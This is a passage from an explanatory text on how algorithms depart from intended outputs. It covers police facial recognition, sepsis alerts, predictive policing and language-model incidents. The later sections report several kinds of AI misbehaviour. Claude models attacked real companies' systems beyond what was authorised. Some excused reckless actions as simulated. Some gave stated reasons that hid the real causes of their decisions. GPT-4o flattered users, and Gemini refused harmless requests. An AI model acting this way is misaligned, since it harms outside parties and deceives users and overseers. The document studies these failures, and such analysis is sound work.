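| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 0.80, the rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Among Black people, the rate differed greatly by sex, and nearly all the false matches came from searches for women. The rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent, but this is based on only 60 volunteers, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 5 and 15 per cent. The difference between Asian men and women could be due to chance.

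At 0.80, the rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for white women. At 0.70 it is only about five times as high, but the gap is 57 percentage points rather than roughly 10. A force that looked only at the ratio might conclude the lower threshold was fairer.

At 0.90 there were no false positives in any group, but the software missed more people who were in the database. It found 97.9 per cent of Asian, 91.3 per cent of white and 86.9 per cent of Black volunteers.

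A false match harms the person wrongly matched in the database, who may become a suspect and usually belongs to the same group as the person in the picture. So the laboratory also estimated who would be falsely matched if the pictures had the same mix of groups as police arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9 per cent of the false matches ranked first, although they account for about 1 per cent of the arrests used in the calculation. White men would make up 29 per cent of those false matches, compared with 69 per cent of arrests.

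The error rates in real searches are probably different. The test pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, while FutureScot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports that image quality can significantly affect these searches. The real database is also about 100 times larger. If each photograph had the same small, independent chance of a false match, a rate of 2.7 per cent with 180,000 photographs would become

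1 − 0.973^(19,000,000 ÷ 180,000) ≈ 94%

with 19 million. This is probably too high, because false matches tend to cluster on certain faces, but it shows why nobody can simply read the operational error rate off the table.

### A higher threshold, for a month

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned possible matches from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

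At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have cut the number with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. Some of the lost matches must have been false, but the 56 and 14 per cent figures include both true and false matches, so they don't show how many. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7 per cent of true matches. Blurred pictures from real cases may score lower, and a strict threshold would then lose many more.

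The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. But the Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the software returned a true match in over 99 per cent of searches where one existed. If that figure comes from the same test, the threshold was about 0.80 or lower.

The choice of threshold depends on how bad a false match is compared with a missed one. Suppose that half of all searches are for people in the database. Using the laboratory's rates, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 changes the results of 1,000 searches as follows:

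| Person in the picture | Extra true matches | Extra searches with a false match |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 36 | 14 |
| White men | 42 | 0 |
| Black women | 47 | 50 |

For white men, the lower threshold appears to do no harm. For Black women, it is worthwhile only if a false match does less harm than a true match does good. Lowering the threshold further, from 0.80 to 0.70, would add 4 true matches and 150 false ones across all groups. A police force benefits from the true matches, but much of the harm from the false ones falls on people outside the force, so the threshold it prefers may be too low for everyone else.

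Setting different thresholds for different groups would not solve the problem. With a threshold of 0.80 for white men and 0.90 for Black women, neither group had false positives in the test. But the software would then miss 9.9 per cent of the Black women in the database and 1.2 per cent of the white men. Someone would also have to classify the person in each picture by race and sex before choosing a threshold.

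### Was it still unintended?

Before September 2024, the police could say that nobody had asked for this pattern and that they didn't know about it. When they restored the lower threshold, they knew it would produce more false matches for some groups. They presumably still did not want any particular false match. The intended output for a search of someone who isn't in the database is an empty list, so d(x) remains above zero. But the council had decided to accept the divergence in return for more leads.

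It would therefore be misleading to call the later errors simply an accident. Under British equality law, a practice that disadvantages a group can be indirect discrimination even if nobody intended it, unless the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The police could argue that catching serious offenders is a legitimate aim, but to show that the lower threshold was proportionate, they would need to know how many of the extra leads were right.

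The people responsible also disagreed with one another. The council raised the threshold, the forces wanted it lowered, and the Home Office says it wants to remove bias from these algorithms entirely. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the problem only in late November 2025. It called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

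When Essex Police found potential bias in its live system, which scans the faces of people passing a camera, it instead stopped using the system, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, the force says it had the results reviewed, sought a further academic assessment and revised its procedures before deciding it could start again.

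The Home Office has bought a replacement for the database's software from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no errors on the volunteers' pictures at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At 7727, for example, it found 95.3 per cent of Black men and 90.2 per cent of Black women. The new software is much better on these pictures, but a force could still bring the bias back by choosing a threshold outside the error-free range, which may be narrower or absent for blurred pictures.

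The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its own findings in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports that police made 291,341 searches of existing images in the year to March 2026 and that 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. The inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. In some cases, officers had relied on possible matches without enough checks. Police also did not always record their use of the software.

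The 74 per cent may not be directly comparable with the earlier 56 per cent, but it is no evidence that the strict threshold had returned. Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned because of a false match. The missing records also make the lack of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring. On 4 November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

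### When people check the output

The Home Office's main defence of the system is that a trained operator and then an investigating officer look at every possible match. The laboratory's test doesn't show how well these checks work, because it covered only the software.

Comparing the faces is hard because the software picks out the most similar ones from a very large collection. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of similar faces that a passport-screening system had selected. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, so experience alone evidently didn't teach them to compare faces. Specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points.

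People who review a system's output can make two kinds of mistake. They can follow a wrong output, which researchers call automation bias when they had the means to notice the error, or they can override a right one. Let *q* be the share of the system's yes-or-no outputs that are right, *a* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer follows, and *b* the share of right outputs that she overrides. Then

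accuracy after review = *q* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *a*)

Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time, and a human reviewer catches 40 per cent of its errors but overrides 5 per cent of its correct outputs. Together they are right 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 89.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the system alone. If she catches the same share of errors, the reviewer lowers accuracy once she overrides more than about 4.4 per cent of correct outputs. She could still be worth having if the errors she catches are the most harmful ones.

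Researchers can measure *a* in experiments by deliberately giving people wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 45 per cent.

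Training in the use of AI doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan six written cases, along with advice from a chatbot. Half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. They scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. Written cases leave out much of what a doctor could check with a real patient, so the effect in a clinic might be smaller.

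Other experiments have found the opposite mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same X-ray. On average, seeing the predictions did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

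*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people alone were better than the system, but to hurt when the system was. The comparison in each experiment is with the better of the two, so the average doesn't show that people generally made AI systems worse. An operator also may not know in advance which of the two is better.

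Reviewers do best when they have information that the system lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania who saw a risk score for each call. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records.

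A police officer who only compares the two photographs again has the same information as the software. If she finds out that the man in the photograph was at work 200 kilometres away, she has new evidence. The Home Office requires officers to look for such evidence, but the inspectors found this kind of check lacking in some cases. A second reviewer adds less if she knows that the software and a colleague have already accepted the match.

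By March 2026, US police had wrongly arrested at least nine people after false face matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its paper *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes such errors as "as much human as machine". Most of the people affected have not been white, but one recent case involved a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail. The Federation also describes a retailer whose staff, acting on false matches, confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. US regulators banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

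### The same model in another hospital

Many American hospitals have used a model from the software company Epic to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 76 to 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and got 63 per cent (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

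At the threshold the hospital had chosen, the model identified only a third of the patients with sepsis, but raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. About 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. So many false alarms give staff good reason to start ignoring alerts, and they may then ignore correct ones too.

This last figure would change in another hospital even if the model worked equally well there. The model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of other patients. If *r* is the share of patients who develop sepsis, then

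share of alerts that are right = 0.33*r* ÷ (0.33*r* + 0.17 × (1 − *r*))

In Michigan, *r*, the share of patients who developed sepsis, was 7 per cent. At that rate, about 13 per cent of alerts should be right, which is close to the actual figure. In a hospital where *r* is 2 per cent, only 4 per cent of alerts would be right. A threshold that suits one hospital can therefore overwhelm the staff of another.

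In a newer study of the same model, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested how well it worked before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. When they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the model ranked patients correctly 62 per cent of the time. This fell to 53 per cent when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection.

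The model had apparently learned partly from what doctors do when they already suspect sepsis. This helps explain why it might not transfer well to other hospitals, where doctors may order tests earlier, later or for different patients. It also makes the model least useful before doctors suspect sepsis, when an early warning would help most. Epic has since revised the model, so these results don't describe the current version.

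Conditions can also change within one hospital. Distribution shift takes two main forms, which are easiest to see if one splits the probability of meeting a patient with features *x* and outcome *y*:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

If only P(*x*) changes, the hospital gets a different mix of patients, but each kind of patient has the same risk as before. A model that was right about every kind of patient would still be right, though the number of alerts could rise or fall. If P(*y* | *x*) changes, patients with the same symptoms have a different risk than before, so the old scores are wrong.

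Covid probably did both. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) compared the three weeks before and after each hospital system's first Covid case. Hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients in the second period, partly because they had cancelled planned operations, but the same unchanged model raised 43 per cent more alerts. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Some of the increase was appropriate, since the remaining patients were sicker. But fever and fast breathing, which had pointed to sepsis, could now be signs of Covid.

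Retraining on new data can help with both forms of shift, if the new records are sound. But a hospital that retrained on a few weeks of Covid patients might do worse once the wave passed. Statistical checks can show that the cases have changed, but the hospital still has to find out whether the relation between symptoms and illness has changed too.

### Patrols that create their own evidence

The world changed in these examples for reasons unrelated to the model, but a model's own decisions can also change the data, creating a feedback loop. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analyse this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) using an urn model, a standard device in probability theory.

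Suppose an urn contains one ball for each crime on record, marked A or B for the district where police found it. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, send a patrol to the district marked on it, and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the police add another ball for that district. A patrol finds a crime with probability λ_A in district A and λ_B in district B. The police never add a ball for the district they didn't visit, even if crimes occurred there.

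Let *p* be the share of balls marked A and *N* the total number of balls. With probability *p*λ_A, the urn gains an A and the share rises by (1 − *p*) ÷ (*N* + 1). With probability (1 − *p*)λ_B, it gains a B and the share falls by *p* ÷ (*N* + 1). The average daily change is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*)(λ_A − λ_B) ÷ (*N* + 1)

If patrols are equally likely to find crime in both districts, this is zero, so nothing corrects an initial error. An urn that begins with 60 balls for A and 40 for B will on average stay at 60 per cent A, even though the right share is 50 per cent. If it begins with one ball of each kind, every long-run share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely.

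If λ_A is larger than λ_B, the change is positive at every share between 0 and 1, so the share keeps rising towards 100 per cent. Suppose λ_A is 12 per cent and λ_B is 8 per cent. A police force might reasonably want to send 60 per cent of its patrols to A, but the urn doesn't stop there. Ignoring chance variation, and starting with 50 balls of each kind, it develops like this:

| Patrols so far | Share sent to A |
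|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1,400 | 59% |
| 4,800 | 67% |
| 478,000 | 91% |

The drift is slow because every old ball stays in the urn. With ten patrols a day, the share would pass 60 per cent within months but take about 130 years to reach 91 per cent. Real systems can drift much faster. If the police always patrol the district with the most recorded crime, and A starts with one more ball than B, every patrol goes to A and B never gets another ball.

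Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that offsets the unequal number of visits. When a patrol finds a crime, the police add the ball only with a probability equal to the other district's share of the urn. The chance of adding an A is then *p*λ_A × (1 − *p*), and the chance of adding a B is (1 − *p*)λ_B × *p*. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the same in both, so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B no matter where the patrols went. In the example, the share settles at

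λ_A ÷ (λ_A + λ_B) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 60%

The correction works only if both districts still get some patrols. It adjusts for the number of visits but not for what officers do on them, so if they notice a larger share of the offences in A, that error remains, as it does in arrest records generally.

Residents' crime reports can also slow the drift, because they reach the police without a patrol. Suppose reports add a ball for A on 12 per cent of days and for B on 8 per cent, on top of what patrols find. A's share then settles at about 65 per cent, which is still above 60, instead of rising to 100. Ensign and colleagues also found that reports reduce the feedback without removing it. Residents may also be less willing to call the police in some districts than in others.

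The mathematics describes what would happen under these rules and doesn't measure how often police forces have behaved this way. *To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) simulated applying a published prediction method to drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. The method would have concentrated patrols in largely Black and low-income areas, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. Oakland's police did not use the method.

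The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles, where officers got patrol maps from an algorithm on some days and from human analysts on others. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference between the two sets of days in the racial make-up of the people arrested. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded the company that sold the software, but random assignment makes it harder for that interest to affect the result.

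The trial doesn't refute the urn model, which describes a bias that builds up over years in data on crimes that police find mainly by looking. The trial compared the algorithm with analysts who may have sent patrols to similar places, and the software predicted burglary and car crime, which victims often report themselves. To test for the bias, a force could send a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen areas and compare what they find with predictions based on its records. Those patrols would also give the model data collected independently of its predictions.

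## How language models depart from what their developers intended

Police use a patrol forecast to answer one question, and they can compare it with the crimes they find. People can ask a language model, such as those behind the chatbot ChatGPT, almost anything and get a response in ordinary prose, so its developer can't write down the intended output for every case. Instead, the developer shapes the outputs indirectly, in several layers.

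Developers first train a language model to predict each next word in a vast collection of text. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on rewards, which are scores for the answers it produces. When someone uses the model, the software also gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt, that the user usually doesn't see. Many models can use tools such as web search, and the results become part of the text they respond to. Each of these training stages and inputs can push outputs in one direction, and a later one can hide or reverse the effect of an earlier one.

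Even the first layer involves more than the data. Suppose that after the words "the nurse said that", 80 per cent of texts continue with "she" and 20 per cent with "he". Training minimises

L = −Σ log P(next word | words before it)

which is smallest when the model gives "she" a probability of 0.8. If the software picks words at random according to their probabilities, 80 per cent of its nurses will be women. If it always picks the most probable word, all of them will be.

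Predicting text is also only a proxy for answering well, because what people usually write after a question isn't always the answer a developer wants. Developers try to correct this by training models with rewards, but rewards introduce other errors.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

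OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the episode to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, adds that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs up or down that users give an answer. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

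An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks about a poor business plan, and two rewards score the possible answers:

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 8 | 6 |
| Users' thumbs | 5 | 9 |

If the thumbs have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

candid: 8 × (1 − *w*) + 5*w* = 8 − 3*w*

flattering: 6 × (1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 6 + 3*w*

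Training favours the flattering answer once *w* exceeds one third. Suppose *w* is 25 per cent and two planned changes would each raise it by 5 points. Either change alone brings *w* to 30 per cent, and training still favours the candid answer, so an engineer who tested the changes one at a time would approve both. Together they bring *w* to 35 per cent, and training then favours the flattering answer.

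OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it probably had much of the same error as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

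OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, so the rewards departed from the company's stated intention. OpenAI described its analysis as an early assessment and gave no measurements, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

### A reward for goblins

OpenAI later traced a more harmless habit in much more detail. After it launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers, and with GPT-5.4 the company noticed an even bigger increase. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), most of the goblins appeared for users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This setting accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses and 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so goblins were

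(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

times as frequent there as elsewhere.

The Nerdy personality's instructions asked for playful language, which partly explained this. OpenAI then compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked.

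This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. Training on rewards changes numbers inside the model that affect all its answers, so a habit learned in one setting can spread to others.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. The examples of good answers used to train it included many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and some that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 used creature words more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these words.

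### Old instructions and new searches in Grok

On the night of 7 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed code behind Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, until xAI disabled it after 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the change had unexpectedly brought in outdated instructions.

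The company removed parts of the system to see what changed, a method called ablation, and identified three responsible lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone and context of a post and to write engaging replies that sounded human. These lines can be harmless in a thread about football, but matching the tone of a hateful thread produces hateful replies.

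Developers can test instructions more easily than training, because they can run the same request with and without one line. But the outdated lines may not be the whole explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier to tell the chatbot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". So an instruction that xAI had chosen encouraged much the same behavior as one it says it included by mistake. Czopek also thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed.

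xAI found two further problems in Grok 4's use of web search (quoted in Willison, 2025). When users asked for its surname, which it doesn't have, Grok searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about a topic, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. In the surname case, Grok retrieved its own earlier output through web search, so a feedback loop can form without retraining.

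### A correction that went too far

In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explains that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people in response to general requests, such as one for football players, because its users live all over the world. The tuning did not account for requests that call for a particular kind of person, including people in a specific historical setting, and some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. Over time the model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

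A model's error differs between requests, so the correction needed differs too. Applying the same correction to every request removes the error only where the two cancel exactly, and creates an error where there was none. If pictures of doctors show 30 percentage points too few women, raising the share of women by 30 points for every request corrects the pictures of doctors. But pictures of medieval monks, which were correct before, then show 30 per cent women.

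### Hiring tests that change the name

Hiring experiments suggest that some language models have also overcorrected, though the results conflict. Researchers show a model the same application under different names and compare its decisions, as economists have long done with employers.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call applicants for 6,006 real entry-level jobs in the US. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a typically Black or a typically white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is therefore

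(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

compared with 1.6 points in a similar experiment on large American employers. No later model significantly favoured white names. Nine of the 13 favoured Black names, two of them only marginally, and the largest gap was 3.01 points, for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also compared men's and women's names:

| Model | Race favoured (gap in points) | Sex favoured (gap in points) |
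|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White (2.12) | Men (1.92) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women (5.80) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black (1.04) | Women (2.12) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suggest that the earliest model reproduced patterns in its training text, and that developers' later training first reversed these patterns and then moved the models towards neutrality. The results fit this explanation, but only one model in the study dates from 2023, and the experiment didn't vary the training.

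The rest of the prompt can matter as much as the name. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias in simple tests that instructed models not to discriminate. They then kept those instructions but added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, favouring Black and female candidates.

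A small preference can also look larger or smaller depending on what share of candidates a model accepts. Suppose two groups' scores both follow a bell curve, and one group scores a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average. If the model accepts 98 per cent of candidates, the groups' acceptance rates differ by about half a percentage point. If it accepts half of them, the rates differ by about 4 percentage points.

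Asking about pay instead of interviews can reverse the apparent direction of the bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. All five gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent depending on the model and on whether it was told to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. One of the five was a DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek model in the table, which may be a different version, favoured women for interviews. The two results are compatible, since an employer can interview more women and still pay them less.

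The résumés also differed in wording, with adjectives such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. Keita and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on 300 résumés and four models to separate the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models when they played the ordinary recruiter, and in one when they played the expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in every case.

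The newest models may show no racial preference in such tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five current models 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings of job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they allowed for the number of tests. The models accepted 56 per cent of job applicants, so a very high acceptance rate can't have hidden a preference. However, the study used only 12 basic profiles in each field, and its rankings of borrowers and patients were too imprecise to rule out effects of the size that earlier research reported.

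The form of the test also affected the rankings. Being listed first raised candidates by 0.11 places, about as much as any demographic effect. When four identical applications appeared under names that suggested different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. But they also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference.

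Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false effect themselves. In one part of the study, rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the groups had received different applications by chance, and once the researchers accounted for this difference, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

These studies measure different things, so their results can't be averaged into a single figure for language model bias. There is fairly strong evidence that several models from 2024 and 2025 favor Black and female candidates. The evidence is weak for the newest models, and none of it implies that women would get equal pay offers.

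### Reasons that leave out the cue

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an employer who reads it could still miss unfair bias. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding justifications in this reasoning even when their decisions depended on race or sex. Removing names didn't eliminate the bias, because the models also responded to membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college.

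Karvonen and Marks tested whether the models were using race and sex internally. They found patterns of activity that differed between groups and, while the models ran, moved this activity to the midpoint between the groups. Gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1 point, although the résumés and instructions had not changed. This is good evidence that information missing from the stated reasons had affected the decisions.

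In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such influences. One AI model proposed features that might affect decisions, and the software added each feature to applications or removed it. The researchers looked for features that changed the tested model's decisions but appeared among its stated reasons in at most 30 per cent of the cases where its decision flipped.

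Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, approved loan applications from people of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one and acceptable in the other.

The search also found effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing, some of which an employer may have good reason to consider. Models often mentioned the feature in their reasoning, and the researchers left those cases out of their results. Reading the reasoning can therefore reveal some influences, but a feature missing from it may still have had an effect. The 12.4 per cent figure is approximate because another AI model judged what counted as a reason.

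### A misconfigured test

Stated reasons also misled Anthropic. Its September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits.

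Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covers the three incidents the company knew about at the time. It describes them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had acted on a false but arguably reasonable belief. The company relied heavily on what the models had written in their reasoning to reach this diagnosis. By September, it had rerun parts of the exercises with altered evidence and changed its diagnosis.

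The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, whose reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the preceding work, were much more likely to take it as a sign that the system was real. When researchers made the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

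In its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified the target as a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. The model continued the attack much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it.

A third model, which Anthropic used only internally, had stopped after concluding that the target was real. In July the company took this as an encouraging sign about newer models. When researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original outcome was probably lucky.

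Anthropic found no single cause in training. The models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever the evidence is unclear, because many training tasks really are simulations. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by reasoning, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. But such reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards weren't directly encouraging it.

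Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 probably contributed. One version had trained on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it was rewarded only for accepting that they were impossible. The other version had not trained on these tasks, and its rewards also discouraged unnecessary questions. This second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, and the company released it.

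In later simulations, Anthropic scored biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version with more of the omitted kind of training averaged about 2.8. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. As with GPT-4o, the developer had chosen a version that people liked using over one supported by weaker evidence.

The incidents would not have happened without both the open connection and the models' conduct. Closing the connection would have prevented them, as Anthropic says, but the models would still behave the same way elsewhere. In simulated tasks outside cybersecurity that were impossible to complete without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60 per cent of runs.

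### When outputs become training data

The spread of the word "goblin" shows why it is getting harder to separate data from algorithms. A reward made the word more common in a model's answers, some of those answers became training examples, and the next model learned from them. Someone who examined only GPT-5.5 could correctly say that its data contained too many goblins, but would miss that they came largely from an earlier training choice.

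Suppose people use an odd word in 0.1 per cent of their answers and a faulty reward doubles a model's use of it. The first model learns from people alone. For each later model, 30 per cent of the examples are the previous model's answers and the rest come from people. The word's frequency before the reward takes effect is then

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × the previous model's frequency

which gives the following results:

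| Model | Before the reward | After the reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100% | 0.200% |
| Second | 0.130% | 0.260% |
| Third | 0.148% | 0.296% |

If the developer removes the reward before training the fourth model, the model still uses the word in about 0.16 per cent of answers because of the old examples. If the developer keeps the reward but uses only examples from people, the rate is 0.20 per cent. The rate returns to 0.10 per cent straight away only if the developer makes both changes. OpenAI likewise removed the reward and filtered its training data.

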